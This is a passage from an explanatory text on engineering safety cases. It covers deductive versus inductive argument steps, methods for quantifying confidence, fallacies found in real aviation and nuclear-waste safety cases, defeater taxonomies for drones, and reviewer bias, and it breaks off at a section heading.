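A decomposition can also appear complete because a word changes its meaning between the subclaims and the claim. Graydon illustrates this with a short program in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. From the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are adjacent to rivers, the program concludes that the Desert Bank is adjacent to a river. The argument is valid in form, but the program uses the same symbol for a financial institution and the side of a river.

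People rarely confuse those two meanings, but the ambiguity of "gives" in the pump's top claim is easier to miss. The word could mean that the motor pushes the drug into the patient. The original two subclaims are enough on that reading if the bag is the right strength, and a reviewer checking the step might well read it that way. The word could also mean that the drug reaches the patient through the pump's tube, which is how a hospital deciding whether to buy the pump would probably read it. The two subclaims are not enough on that reading. If the reviewer and the hospital each use the meaning that suits their own task, the hospital will believe that someone has checked for an overdose by gravity when nobody has.

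According to Rushby, Graydon recommends reading an argument as if each defined term were replaced by its definition. The claim about the pump would then become "the drug never reaches the patient through the pump's tube faster than the doctor prescribed". Its two subclaims would be about a motor and a number on a keypad, so a reviewer would have good reason to ask what else can move fluid through a tube.

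## Whether subclaims must guarantee the claim

Michael Holloway, a researcher at NASA, explains safety cases with a story about a teenager called Jon, who wants his friend Tim to drive him to a game. Jon's father asks for a case that Tim is a safe driver. The case has four subclaims: Tim has satisfied all the legal requirements for driving, he has not been in an accident, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing is going on in his life that might make him drive less safely than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby, who retell the story, find the subclaims reasonable but doubt they are sufficient. If Tim has only ever driven in daylight, he could be dangerous on a dark, wet road even if all four are true.

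This step is inductive, because the subclaims make the claim likely without guaranteeing it. Many fathers would accept it, and engineers have long accepted similar steps in safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby want to remove inductive steps with their method, Assurance 2.0, in which every step from subclaims to a claim should be deductive. Uncertainty then remains only in the evidence and in assumptions that the author has declared.

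### Toulmin's model and the traditional view

The usual defence of inductive steps is that engineers never know everything about a machine and its surroundings, so an honest argument can only make its conclusion likely. Writers on safety cases often cite the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided everyday arguments into parts in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his best-known example, someone claims that Harry is a British subject and offers the fact that Harry was born in Bermuda. The warrant connecting the two is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. The nationality laws support the warrant and are called its backing. A qualifier such as "presumably" shows how firmly the speaker holds the claim, and a rebuttal gives the exceptions, such as when both of Harry's parents were foreigners.

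A warrant is like a side-claim, but it may hold only "generally". For the infusion pump, a warrant might be that a pump whose motor and setting are controlled generally does not overdose anyone, with the rebuttal "unless fluid runs in by gravity". Here the author discloses the gap but does not close it, so the reader has to decide how much the exception matters.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reports that the literature on safety arguments draws mainly on the philosophy of informal argument, especially Toulmin. In *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, Rushby (2015) complains that papers frequently cite Toulmin without explaining how to use his methods. He also objects to Toulmin's denial that we can judge reasoning separately from the truth of its premises. Rushby thinks this might suit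 disputes about religion or ethics, where people may not share basic principles, but a safety reviewer needs to judge the two separately. Still, Toulmin's layout doesn't require anyone to accept weak steps, since the qualifier can also be "necessarily".

### Rushby's argument against gaps

Rushby starts from the repair described in the previous section: an inductive step would become deductive if its author added some missing statement. He then reasons as follows:

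1. Any doubt about the step is doubt about the missing statement.
2. If the author knew anything about that statement, it would be irresponsible not to add it.
3. The author has not added it, so the author must know nothing about it.
4. Nobody can therefore estimate how large the doubt is.

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) insist on deductive steps because, they argue, a reviewer cannot tell whether the gap in an inductive step is trivial or hides a fatal flaw.

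The argument is weakest at the third line. People can know roughly how big a gap is without knowing what is in it. Suppose a company reviews 40 finished projects and finds that its hazard analysis missed a serious hazard in two of them. It could put the chance of a miss in the next project at about 5%, although nobody could name the hazard. Rushby would cite a record like this to support a side-claim that a hazard list is complete, and someone writing an inductive step could cite it too.

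Rushby (2020) gives a better reply in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*. If a method allows inductive steps, the author doesn't have to show how close to deductive each one is. The author with the record of 40 projects could leave it out. Under the deductive rule, the author has to state the side-claim that the list is complete and then find support for it.

Rushby also argues that reviewers can check deductive steps one at a time, which matters because safety cases are usually too large to hold in mind all at once. If a step has a gap, either the gap is insignificant, in which case the author could have called the step deductive, or something elsewhere in the case deals with it. For example, a chapter on nurse training might cover what happens when someone takes the pump's tube out of its mechanism. A reviewer of the original two subclaims would have to know about that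 chapter to judge the step, and so might have to read the entire case to judge any part of it.

### Indefeasible confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby call the kind of confidence they want "indefeasible", a term from the philosophy of knowledge. Rushby explains it with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. The fact that the clock has stopped is a defeater, meaning information that would take away her justification for the belief if she learned it. A belief is indefeasible if it has no defeaters or, more realistically, if we cannot imagine any new information that would change our minds.

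The regulator in the second section, who approved a safe press on the basis of a faulty safety case, was in Alice's position. The press was safe because of a guard that the case never mentioned. Rushby wants safety cases to rule out this kind of luck, and he thinks a gap in a step could leave a defeater unnoticed. He allows doubts to remain if someone has identified them and is confident that they would not change the decision.

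An author closes the gap between the subclaims and the claim by adding a side-claim, and the whole argument can stay in plain English. The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the name "natural language deductivism" for treating ordinary-language arguments as if they were intended to be deductive. She meant it as a criticism, because most informal arguments are not attempts at deduction. Rushby adopts the name "with pride", since he is proposing a standard for safety cases, not describing how people argue in general.

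The premises of such an argument only have to be reasonable or plausible, so its conclusion is no more certain than they are. Rushby says that the overall argument is still inductive, but all of its uncertainty lies in the assessment of evidence. Confining the uncertainty there helps only if someone weighs the evidence well. In an example with invented numbers, he supposes a correct program passes its tests 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one passes 33% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the program is correct is 99.5%, but it was already about 98.5% before anyone ran a test.

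Rushby would therefore also compare the two pass rates, using a measure that philosophers have proposed for the weight of evidence. If E is the evidence and C the claim, the measure is:

`(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C))`

The measure is close to 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. For these tests it is only 0.49, partly because the method of judging test results is unreliable in this example. If the engineers first check that the specification is suitable for testing, incorrect programs pass only 13% of the time and the measure rises to 0.76.

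### Objections to the deductive rule

The pump example showed that a false side-claim can make a step valid without making anyone safer. Assurance 2.0 does not rule this out. Bloomfield and Rushby normally treat a branch that ends in an unsupported claim as unfinished, but they consider it complete if the author explicitly marks the claim as an assumption. Their defence is that a reviewer can see and challenge a written assumption. Rushby contrasts two authors. One says that a claim holds under certain conditions but that there may be others, while the other lists the conditions and says "this is where we make our stand". Writing the assumption down does little good if no reviewer challenges it. A regulator who adopted the deductive rule would also need a rule about which side-claims may go without support.

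A deductive argument could also give false comfort, because a diagram in which every step is valid looks like a proof even when the support for its side-claims is weak. Rushby expects the explicit side-claim to alert reviewers and raise the stakes for the author. He may be right, but a tired reviewer could also see "all hazards have been identified", find a document attached and move on. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to give reviewers the same faulty argument with and without the side-claim and count how many notice the fault.

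Cassano and colleagues hold that the complexity and uncertainty involved in safety arguments prevent them from being deductive, so subclaims cannot be required to guarantee the claim. Rushby attributes the same view to a 2019 paper by Chechik, Salay, Viger and others. He "emphatically" rejects it because he thinks the whole point of a safety case is to manage complexity and uncertainty. He accepts that deductive steps may be very hard to construct, but says this may simply reflect how hard it is to show that a system is safe, in which case inductive steps would not really save effort. Authors can also choose intermediate claims that make the argument manageable, as a mathematician chooses lemmas for a proof. Rushby speculates that this will be easier for claims that software is correct than for claims that a whole system is safe, and says that experiments are needed.

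Sampling is a common reason why subclaims seem unable to guarantee a claim, since no finite set of tests can guarantee that a program will work on every input. Rushby treats this as a doubt about the evidence, which more tests can reduce. He distinguishes it from a doubt that would make the tests worthless, such as whether the engineers tested another version of the software. The person writing the argument has to rule that out, perhaps with a separate subclaim and records of the version tested.

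Rushby also concedes that his approach depends on being able to know and list what might happen. He thinks designers of a conventional airliner can do this, partly because they make conservative choices to keep the aircraft predictable. It is harder for a self-driving car on a busy motorway, because other drivers may act unexpectedly and even the car's makers may not understand its software.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) make an exception for such cases in *Assurance 2.0*. They want steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", but they accept inductive steps in early drafts, and in a finished case if there is absolutely no alternative, as long as the author acknowledges the gap. In practice, both camps could approve a case with an inductive step. They differ over whether the author must admit that the step is inductive and explain why.

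### Weaker arguments for less dangerous systems

Developers want to spend less on software for a cabin light than on software for a flight control. The guidelines for aircraft software, DO-178C, set 71 objectives for the most critical software and only 26 for a much less critical level. If the full set of objectives corresponds to a valid argument, it is hard to see how the argument could remain valid after most of them are removed.

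For a less critical case, Rushby would allow weaker evidence or a restructured argument, but not the deletion of subclaims. He then raises an objection to his own rule. Some tests might give weak support to the subclaim that a program has no faults, but strong support to the more modest subclaim that it has no faults of certain kinds. Using the modest subclaim would make the next step inductive. Both versions rest on the same evidence and arguably leave the same doubt, yet Rushby approves of only the first. His reason, which he calls pragmatic, is that we have a rigorous procedure for evaluating deductive steps and none for inductive ones.

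This answer is compatible with Graydon's point that the doubt only moves. Rushby says that reviewers can deal with the doubt better once it has moved. This is plausible, but it is a claim about reviewers that logic cannot settle.

### How confidence adds up

Validity also makes a difference to what we can calculate. Let the doubt about a statement be one minus our confidence in it, with confidence expressed as a probability. If a step is valid and its claim is false, at least one of the subclaims or the side-claim must be false too. The probability that at least one of several statements is false is never greater than the sum of their separate doubts. So for a valid step with subclaims S₁ to Sₙ and side-claim W:

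`doubt(C) ≤ doubt(S₁) + … + doubt(Sₙ) + doubt(W)`

Suppose we have 0.99 confidence in each of five subclaims and 0.95 in the side-claim. The doubts add up to 5 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.10, so our confidence in the claim should be at least 0.90. If every step is valid, we can add the doubts in the same way for a whole case. With thirty lowest-level claims at 0.99 each, including those that support the side-claims, confidence in the top claim is at least 0.70. To guarantee 0.95, we would need more than 0.998 confidence in each of the thirty.

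These figures are minimums that hold however the statements are related. If the thirty claims were independent, we could multiply the confidences and get about 0.74. But claims that look separate may depend on the same thing. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of two subclaims about keeping computer tasks apart, one about timing and the other about memory. A single operating system might enforce both, so one fault could make both subclaims false.

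For an invalid step, confidence in the subclaims gives no minimum at all. We could be completely certain that the pump's motor never exceeds its setting and that the setting never exceeds the prescription, and still have no idea how often nurses leave the tube open. Let `g` be the probability that all the subclaims are true and the claim is false. The most we can say is:

`doubt(C) ≤ doubt(S₁) + … + doubt(Sₙ) + g`

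We learn nothing about `g` from evidence for the subclaims. If a side-claim makes the step valid, `g` is at most the doubt about the side-claim, because the side-claim must be false for the claim to fail while all the subclaims hold. A defender of inductive steps could estimate `g` directly and get an equally good answer, but the side-claim gives the author a specific statement to investigate when making that estimate.

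In their 2020 paper on Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby wrongly state that summing the doubts of the subclaims is also sound for steps that are not deductive. The pump is a counterexample, since the doubts of its two subclaims could be zero while the claim is false. In their later derivation, they assume that the subclaims and the side-claim together entail the claim.

Even for valid arguments, the minimum soon becomes too low to be useful. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case with four levels, in which every claim rests on three subclaims and a side-claim, giving 256 statements at the bottom. With 0.99 confidence in each, multiplication gives less than 0.08 for the top claim, and summing the doubts guarantees no confidence at all. They do not conclude that aircraft are unsafe, partly because the calculation ignores an aircraft's duplicate equipment and the control software that corrects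 many small errors within moments.

### Twelve published ways of calculating confidence

Graydon and Holloway examined twelve more elaborate calculation methods that other researchers had proposed. Five used Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each statement depends on others. Six used theories of evidence that separate disbelief from lack of information, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each method's published example, then altered the example to see whether the answer stayed sensible.

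They found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. Two others had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the last one's example was not suitable for a test. Rushby later wrote that all twelve could give implausible results, which overstates the finding.

One of the failures concerns the completeness of a hazard list. Zhao and colleagues had calculated about 89% confidence that a system was safe, given that its developers had eliminated two hazards and that there was 85% confidence in the completeness of the hazard analysis. Graydon and Holloway changed only the 85%. Raising it to 99.9% gave 90.0% confidence in safety, and lowering it to 0.1% still gave 86.4%. Someone almost sure that the analysis had missed something would therefore still have been fairly confident that the system was safe. Summing the doubts would have guaranteed no minimum level of confidence in safety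 with this side-claim at 0.1%.

In another method, by Ayoub and colleagues, good evidence about some hazards can mask bad evidence about another. Graydon and Holloway applied it to an argument with 21 hazards and got a score of 0.80 for how well the evidence supported the top claim. When they supposed that the evidence about one hazard was very poor, the score fell only to 0.77. When they then relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the score dropped to 0.08, which made the argument unacceptable instead of acceptable by the method's own standard.

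A counterexample shows that a method can go wrong, but not how often. Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that a flawed method might still be accurate in most cases, but they found little evidence that any of the twelve methods was. They recommend further validation before anyone relies on these methods to approve a critical system, and warn that readers may trust a number more than a verbal judgement even when the number is no better supported.

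### Choosing the formula to fit the step

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend multiplying confidences or summing doubts for general use. Both calculations give very low confidence for large cases and take almost no account of how the argument works. They now choose a formula based on why a step has several subclaims. The table applies four of their formulas to three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, leaving out the side-claim.

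| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | at least 0.55 |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Each covers an equal share of the possible situations | average of the three | 0.85 |
| Each supports the whole claim in a different way, and they fail independently | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 0.997 |

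The last row would suit a claim that a program contains no unreachable code, backed by testing and other independent kinds of analysis. If one misses a problem, another may catch it. The author needs a side-claim that the analyses are independent, and Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by the confidence in that side-claim.

They recommend averaging confidence in the subclaims when an argument is divided by hazard, weighting each subclaim by its share of the risk. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from other cases, such as both together. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, which gives a weighted average of 90.5%. This makes sense if exactly one of these situations will arise and the claim is only about that one. But if the claim is that the system is safe in all three, we cannot be more than 80% confident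 in it, because it is false whenever the third subclaim is false.

An average can also hide a bad result in the way Graydon and Holloway described. Twenty subclaims at 0.99 and one at 0.05 average about 0.95. Bloomfield and Rushby say that their method is not susceptible to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, and they calculate confidence only after checking that the argument is sound. A reviewer who made that check properly would already have rejected the subclaim at 0.05, but one who skipped the check and looked only at the average would see nothing wrong.

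## Fallacies found in real safety cases

If Viger and colleagues are right, real safety cases should contain faulty decompositions. Murphy and colleagues and several other research groups cite one small study, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), as evidence of fallacies in real cases. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues read three industrial safety cases for the study and recorded all the reasoning they thought was faulty.

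They had previously analysed failures of safety-critical systems, including one that contributed to a major airline accident, in a system that warns when aircraft fly too low. These analyses made them suspect that fallacies were common in safety arguments. To test this, they looked for publicly available safety arguments and found eight, from fields such as air traffic management, car engineering, commuter rail and nuclear engineering. They chose three that people without expert knowledge of the field could follow.

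Two of the four researchers read each case separately. They highlighted any reasoning that seemed faulty and wrote a short note explaining why. They then compared notes and agreed on which comments pointed to fallacies. The total in the table counts a fallacy only once if both readers marked it.

| Safety case | What they read | Reader A | Reader B | Marked by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
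| Reduced vertical separation of aircraft | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Whole airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Opalinus Clay waste repository | 22 pages of text | 3, of which 1 later withdrawn | 0 | 0 | 2 |

### Flying aircraft closer together

EUROCONTROL, a European air traffic organisation, proposed reducing the minimum vertical distance between aircraft so that more of them could use the same airspace. Its safety case was a prose document with a GSN version of the argument in an appendix, and the two readers examined only the appendix. About two-thirds of the 29 fallacies they found in it were fallacies of relevance, in which a premise has no bearing on the claim it is supposed to support.

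One part of the argument was about training flight crews. Its claim was that there was sufficient direct evidence that the training design was valid. Three of its four premises were that aspects of the training programme had been specified, and only the fourth was relevant to whether the design was valid.

A bad course can be specified as thoroughly as a good one. Suppose the documents set out the lessons, the length of the course and the pass mark, but no lesson covers what to do when the equipment that holds the aircraft at its altitude fails. The three premises about specification would be true, but the crews would be unprepared for that failure.

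But irrelevant premises don't make a decomposition invalid, because adding a useless subclaim to a valid step leaves it valid. Greenwell and colleagues do not say whether the fourth premise was enough to establish the claim. If it was, the other three were unnecessary. If not, the step had a gap, which a reviewer who saw four boxes under the claim might easily have overlooked.

### Arguing about an airspace region by region

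The whole-airspace case came from a preliminary study of whether all the airspace of EUROCONTROL's member states could have a single safety case. It contained two arguments for the claim that "the airspace is safe". One was organized by geographic area, and the other was about the rules for managing traffic across the whole airspace.

Neither argument covered how the areas interact, such as when a controller hands an aircraft over to the controller of the next area. As Greenwell and colleagues point out, traffic could follow the safety rules within every area and still break them in the airspace as a whole. Both readers marked both arguments as fallacies of composition, in which someone infers that a whole has a property because its parts do, without considering how the parts interact.

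The gap is easier to see with a narrower claim. Suppose "safe" means only that no two aircraft come too close to each other, and each subclaim covers pairs of aircraft within a single region. No subclaim applies to two aircraft on opposite sides of a boundary, so the author would need a further subclaim about such pairs. The decomposition might seem complete because the regions cover every point in the airspace, but the claim is about pairs of aircraft, and the two aircraft in a pair can be in different regions.

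*Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) used the same safety case to develop a vocabulary for software that would detect fallacies. When an author argued that a system was safe because its components were, the software would check for a statement that the components do not interact. This check would have caught the omission in the airspace case, but an author could not truthfully add that statement, since aircraft constantly fly from one region to another. The author would instead have to show that the interactions are safe.

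### Storing nuclear waste for ten million years

The Opalinus Clay is a geological formation in the Zürcher Weinland region of Switzerland. The safety case for a radioactive waste repository there claims that the clay is stable enough for the repository to meet its safety requirements for at least the next ten million years. Both readers found this the most compelling of the three cases. Reader B marked no fallacies in it. Reader A marked three, but the readers later agreed that one of these was sound reasoning.

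Greenwell and colleagues discuss weak points in the safety case. A panel of experts chose which uncertain scenarios to analyse. The safety case describes how the panel did this, but not which suggestions it rejected or why, so a reviewer cannot judge whether the list of scenarios is complete. The safety case also describes its treatment of uncertainties as pessimistic or conservative, but gives no evidence for this.

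The remaining point is the safety case's assumption that anyone who disturbs the repository in the future will have only present-day technology or moderate developments of it. Greenwell and colleagues admit that it is difficult to imagine how anyone could avoid this assumption. Because the safety case states it openly, a reviewer could at least see it and ask how much depends on it.

The readers found the fewest fallacies in the case written as bulleted text and far more in the two airspace cases, which used GSN diagrams. Three cases are too few to attribute the difference to the notation, and the airspace cases were also at an earlier stage. Comparing the three can't show whether informality causes errors, because all of them were informal.

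### How little the two readers agreed

In the aircraft separation case, only 4 of the 29 fallacies were marked by both readers. Greenwell and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to an inference that was repeated in the safety case. The most common fallacy was "using the wrong reasons", with 16 instances, and 15 of them involved that inference. Reader A marked the first few instances and ignored the rest, while Reader B marked every one.

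This explains why Reader B marked 15 instances of that fallacy and Reader A only 5, but it doesn't explain the rest of the disagreement. All four shared marks were for the repeated inference. Reader A marked 11 other fallacies and Reader B marked 3, with none in common. If we count the repeated inference as one fault, the readers found 15 different faults between them and agreed on one.

The readers each marked two ambiguous uses of language in the separation case, but not the same two. Reader A found more kinds of fallacies, which Greenwell and colleagues think may be because Reader A had more experience with logic and argumentation.

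The readers agreed a little more often on the whole-airspace case, on 4 of 14 fallacies. Two of these were the composition fallacies and the other two were about language. Only Reader A marked the four red herrings (irrelevant, distracting material) and two omissions of key evidence, and only Reader B marked the remaining four problems with language.

So little overlap could mean that each reader missed many real fallacies, in which case a third reader would probably have found more, or that each marked some steps that were not fallacious. The discussion afterwards is some evidence against the second interpretation, since the readers accepted nearly all of each other's marks in the published tables. But this is a weak check, because they were colleagues testing their own hypothesis that fallacies were common, and nobody who had written the safety cases was there to answer them.

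Graydon adds that we should not expect perfect agreement, because one bad step can fit the definitions of several fallacies. If one reader called a step a hasty generalisation and the other said it used the wrong reasons, the step could appear in the table as two fallacies, each noticed by only one reader. The true number of faulty steps would then be lower than 29, and the agreement between the readers would be higher. Greenwell and colleagues used two readers to find more fallacies, not to measure agreement.

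### How much three cases can tell us

Greenwell and colleagues concluded that their results supported the hypothesis that fallacies are prevalent in safety arguments, but their sample is too small to support this. They picked three cases out of eight because outsiders could follow them, and the eight were only those that companies and public bodies had made available. The results show that fallacies occur in real safety cases, but not how common they are.

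Both airspace cases were preliminary. Greenwell and colleagues justify including them by noting that the fallacies could still be corrected before the plans were put into practice. That is a good reason to review a draft, but we can't assume that any version a regulator approved had the same faults. The study does not cover how regulators reviewed any of the three cases.

The readers also looked only at the GSN diagrams in the two airspace cases, so some of the missing premises may be in the surrounding text. Neither reader needed to know much about air traffic or geology. An outsider might object to a step that any air traffic controller could easily complete, or overlook a missing hazard that would be obvious to a controller.

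Greenwell and colleagues stated that they were examining the arguments, not the safety of the systems. The flight crew training could have been excellent even though three of the premises about it were irrelevant.

It is also unclear how many of the 45 fallacies in the three cases were faults of decomposition. The two composition fallacies certainly were, but they were the same omission in two versions of an argument. Five were omissions of key evidence, which could mean that a subclaim was missing or that an existing one had too little support. Ten were about language, which matters to a decomposition if a word changes meaning between the subclaims and the claim. The study is preliminary and contains only one clear example of a faulty decomposition in a real safety case.

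### Thirty-three fallacies in eight groups

To help engineers find such errors, Greenwell and colleagues wrote a list of fallacies likely to occur in safety arguments. They started from five general catalogues of fallacies, the longest of which had 107 entries. They removed the fallacies that seemed irrelevant to safety, merged those that were nearly the same, and divided the remaining 33 into eight groups.

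| Group | Number of fallacies | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 2 | The author uses the claim as one of its own premises, or defines a term so that the claim is trivially true |
| Diversionary arguments | 2 | Irrelevant material distracts the reader from a weakly supported claim |
| Fallacious appeals | 6 | The author cites an irrelevant authority, concept or comparison |
| Mathematical fallacies | 5 | The author makes a mistake about probability or statistics |
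| Unsupported assertions | 3 | The author makes a claim without evidence |
| Anecdotal arguments | 5 | The author shows that a claim holds in some circumstances but not that it holds in general |
| Omission of key evidence | 5 | An otherwise complete argument lacks evidence that it needs |
| Linguistic fallacies | 5 | Misleading wording suggests a conclusion that the argument does not justify |

The fallacies were first grouped by how they undermine an argument, whether through irrelevant premises, unacceptable inferences or insufficient evidence. But to find the right group, a reviewer would already have to know what was wrong with the argument. The eight groups that replaced these mostly correspond to things a reviewer can see, such as statistics or an appeal to a standard.

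The list does not separate faults of decomposition from faults of evidence, but several entries are clearly faults of decomposition. Three of these appeared earlier in the infusion pump example: fallacious composition in the mismatched units of the keypad software and the motor controller, a false dichotomy in the split between mains and battery power, and equivocation in the word "gives".

Oversimplification is a less obvious example. Greenwell and colleagues use the term for arguments that rely on results from a model without showing that the model corresponds to the real system. The missing side-claim is that the two correspond, and running the model more times would not supply it.

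"Arguing from ignorance" concerns whether a list is complete. In one example, an author writes that all credible hazards have been identified because there is no evidence that any others pose a threat. This is fallacious if nobody has looked for other hazards, but not if the author cites a sufficiently exhaustive search that found none, as in Graydon's example of the empty garage.

A circular argument differs from all of these because it passes the test for validity. If the only subclaim is the claim itself, the claim cannot be false when the subclaim is true. But the decomposition gives nobody a reason to believe the claim.

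Entries such as "insufficient sample size" and "unrepresentative sample" are usually faults in the evidence. An engineer who tested only three pumps might need to test more, but the decomposition above the test results could still be good.

Some of the exclusions are questionable. Greenwell and colleagues left out wilful deception because they assumed that safety arguments do not contain it. They left out formal fallacies because a purely deductive argument can be written in symbols and checked by machine. But a deductive argument written in English may never be checked that way. Graydon notes that none of the fallacies they found in the three cases was strictly formal, though three cases are a small sample from which to conclude that formal fallacies are rare.

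They also excluded hasty generalisation and "drawing the wrong conclusion", although they had found four instances of the first and three of the second in the aircraft separation case. They considered hasty generalisation too broad, since most of the other fallacies also involve too little evidence. An engineer using the list would therefore have to find another name for these errors.

### Counting errors in a security standard

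Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, found many more errors, but they were examining a standard rather than a safety case. The standard was the Common Criteria, which is used internationally to evaluate the security of information technology products. Its users assume that a product is secure enough if it meets the standard's requirements, and Graydon and Kelly wanted to know whether that inference was sound.

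Graydon wrote out the implied argument in GSN, keeping as close as possible to the standard's own words so that any flaws in the standard would also appear in the diagram. He then went through it a few steps at a time, looking for vague wording, unstated assumptions, known fallacies and missing evidence. This took several weeks. He recorded 173 issues and then checked each one against the standard. He discarded 52 of them because they did not reflect a defect in the standard, which left 121:

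- 60 were about missing or inadequate evidence.
- 28 were about misleading or inadequate explanation.
- 33 were about other things, mainly vagueness.

One issue was whether customers receive the same product that the evaluators examined. At higher assurance levels, the standard requires source code, or an equivalent description, detailed enough to generate the product without further design decisions. But showing that a developer could have generated the product from this code does not show that the developer did. If the product came from a different version, the tests and reviews of the code would not be evidence about it. Other requirements in the standard partly address this, but Graydon and Kelly did not think they were enough.

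We can't tell how many of the 60 issues about evidence are faults of decomposition. Graydon and Kelly include both arguments that are invalid because a whole premise is missing and arguments that would merely be stronger with more evidence. An example of the second kind is their criticism that the standard doesn't require tests of the complete system in addition to tests against its specification. They accept that the existing evidence supports the claim but think that system tests could catch a mistake in it.

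The count also depends on one person's judgement. Graydon had experience with critical systems but no particular expertise in software security, and nobody repeated the analysis independently. He left the companion document that tells evaluators how to apply the standard out of his analysis, though readers might use it to clarify some of the vague passages. However, committees had already reviewed and revised the Common Criteria several times without correcting these issues, either because they missed them or because they did not think them worth correcting.

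### Defeaters in later safety cases

More recent researchers have looked for defeaters of every kind, not only fallacies. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) searched papers from 2004 to 2024 for safety arguments with defeaters. They found 10 suitable papers containing six safety arguments, including their own work on small drones. Two of the researchers independently labelled each defeater, and the group then combined the labels into seven categories. The examples in the table are about drones.

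| Category | Example of a defeater |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The only evidence that the battery will last for an eight-minute flight is from two one-minute flights |
| Context | The battery comes loose during the flight |
| Validity of evidence | The tests of the maximum wind speed did not include turbulence |
| Requirements | The diagnostics do not check the communications system |
| Structure | A short circuit damages the transmitter and there is no backup |
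| Adversaries | Someone deliberately jams the radio signal |
| Uncertainty | Something nobody foresaw makes the drone misidentify an obstacle |

A defeater about the drone's surroundings can reveal a missing subclaim. In the battery example, the goal is that the battery will be adequate for the mission, considering its charge, health, monitoring, self-diagnostics and the mission's length. An author could support a subclaim for each of these well, but the battery could still fall off. The argument would also need a subclaim that the battery stays attached.

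We cannot use the taxonomy to estimate how often safety cases have such gaps. Gohar and colleagues frequently found papers with partial safety cases but no mention of defeaters, and they excluded these, so every argument in their sample had at least one defeater. They acknowledge that the sample was small because few safety cases are public.

For logical fallacies, they adopted 18 kinds from Greenwell and colleagues' work. They sorted these by relevance, acceptability and sufficiency, a scheme that Greenwell and colleagues had tried and abandoned in 2006. Some of their examples show how hard it is to label fallacies consistently. One example they give of the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that past random events affect future ones, is the claim that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights had no problems. But those flights are evidence about the drone. If it had a 3% chance of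 failing on each flight, it would have less than a 5% chance of completing 100 flights without a failure. The claim goes too far because 100 flights cannot rule out rarer failures, or failures in conditions that the drone has not yet met.

The same group reviewed 46 papers for *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on how to record defeaters. The paper reports that several published defeaters were too general to be useful and amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". It proposes a standard form for recording what the doubt is, why it matters, when and where it applies, who raised it and how to deal with it.

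One completed form concerns a drone that uses several sensors to detect nearby aircraft. The safety argument assumed that combining the sensors would make detection more reliable. But if the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them can amplify errors that they share. Writing out the reason for the doubt showed that the original argument was missing a side-claim that the sensors' errors were sufficiently independent.

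Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested the forms with users, and they warn that safety case authors could make a case look more thoroughly examined than it is by recording many minor defeaters and leaving out the serious ones. A long list of defeaters could therefore come from a careful review or from an attempt to impress the regulator, and we could not tell which by counting them.

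## Why reviewers miss faulty steps and what helps them

Greenwell and colleagues' two readers looked for fallacies in the same diagrams, and each marked many steps that the other had passed over. A regulator's reviewer usually has far more to read and has to check other things too. Engineers have suggested that such a reviewer might miss a faulty step because the reviewer expects the system to be safe, the document is long, side-claims are missing, words are ambiguous, or the reviewer depends on the author for information. They mostly support these explanations with experience and general psychology, not with measurements of people reviewing safety cases.

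### Expecting the system to be safe

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and remember information that supports what we already believe. The author of a safety case starts from the claim that the system is safe and may spend years collecting support for it. SCSC quotes Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor, who therefore wants certification to focus on trying to show that a system is unsafe. It also quotes Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft and complained that safety cases tend to give the answer the customer or designer wants.

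SCSC blames this partly on official definitions. The UK Military Aviation Authority defines a safety case as a compelling case that an air system is safe, so an author who concludes that it isn't safe seems to have failed at the task. Under ONR's definition, the author describes the risks and the measures against them, and someone else reaches the verdict.

People also tend to scrutinise evidence against their beliefs more closely than evidence for them, so a reviewer who expects a pump to be safe might search a failed test for mistakes but accept a passed test at once. SCSC takes such biases from general psychology and argues that they affect safety cases. This is plausible, but it does not measure how many faults reviewers miss because of them.

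SCSC replies to Leveson that a good safety case also includes a search for reasons why the system is unsafe, and it would change the definition to cover both safe and unsafe characteristics. The unsafe characteristics could go in the same document or in a separate "unsafe case", as long as whoever is responsible for the system considers both sides before deciding. SCSC does not go as far as Leveson, because a case that presented only reasons why the system is unsafe could be biased in the other direction. On this view, a safety case can succeed by showing that nobody can yet support its top claim, although a manufacturer facing a delivery deadline might see that result as a failure.

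### Long documents and missing information

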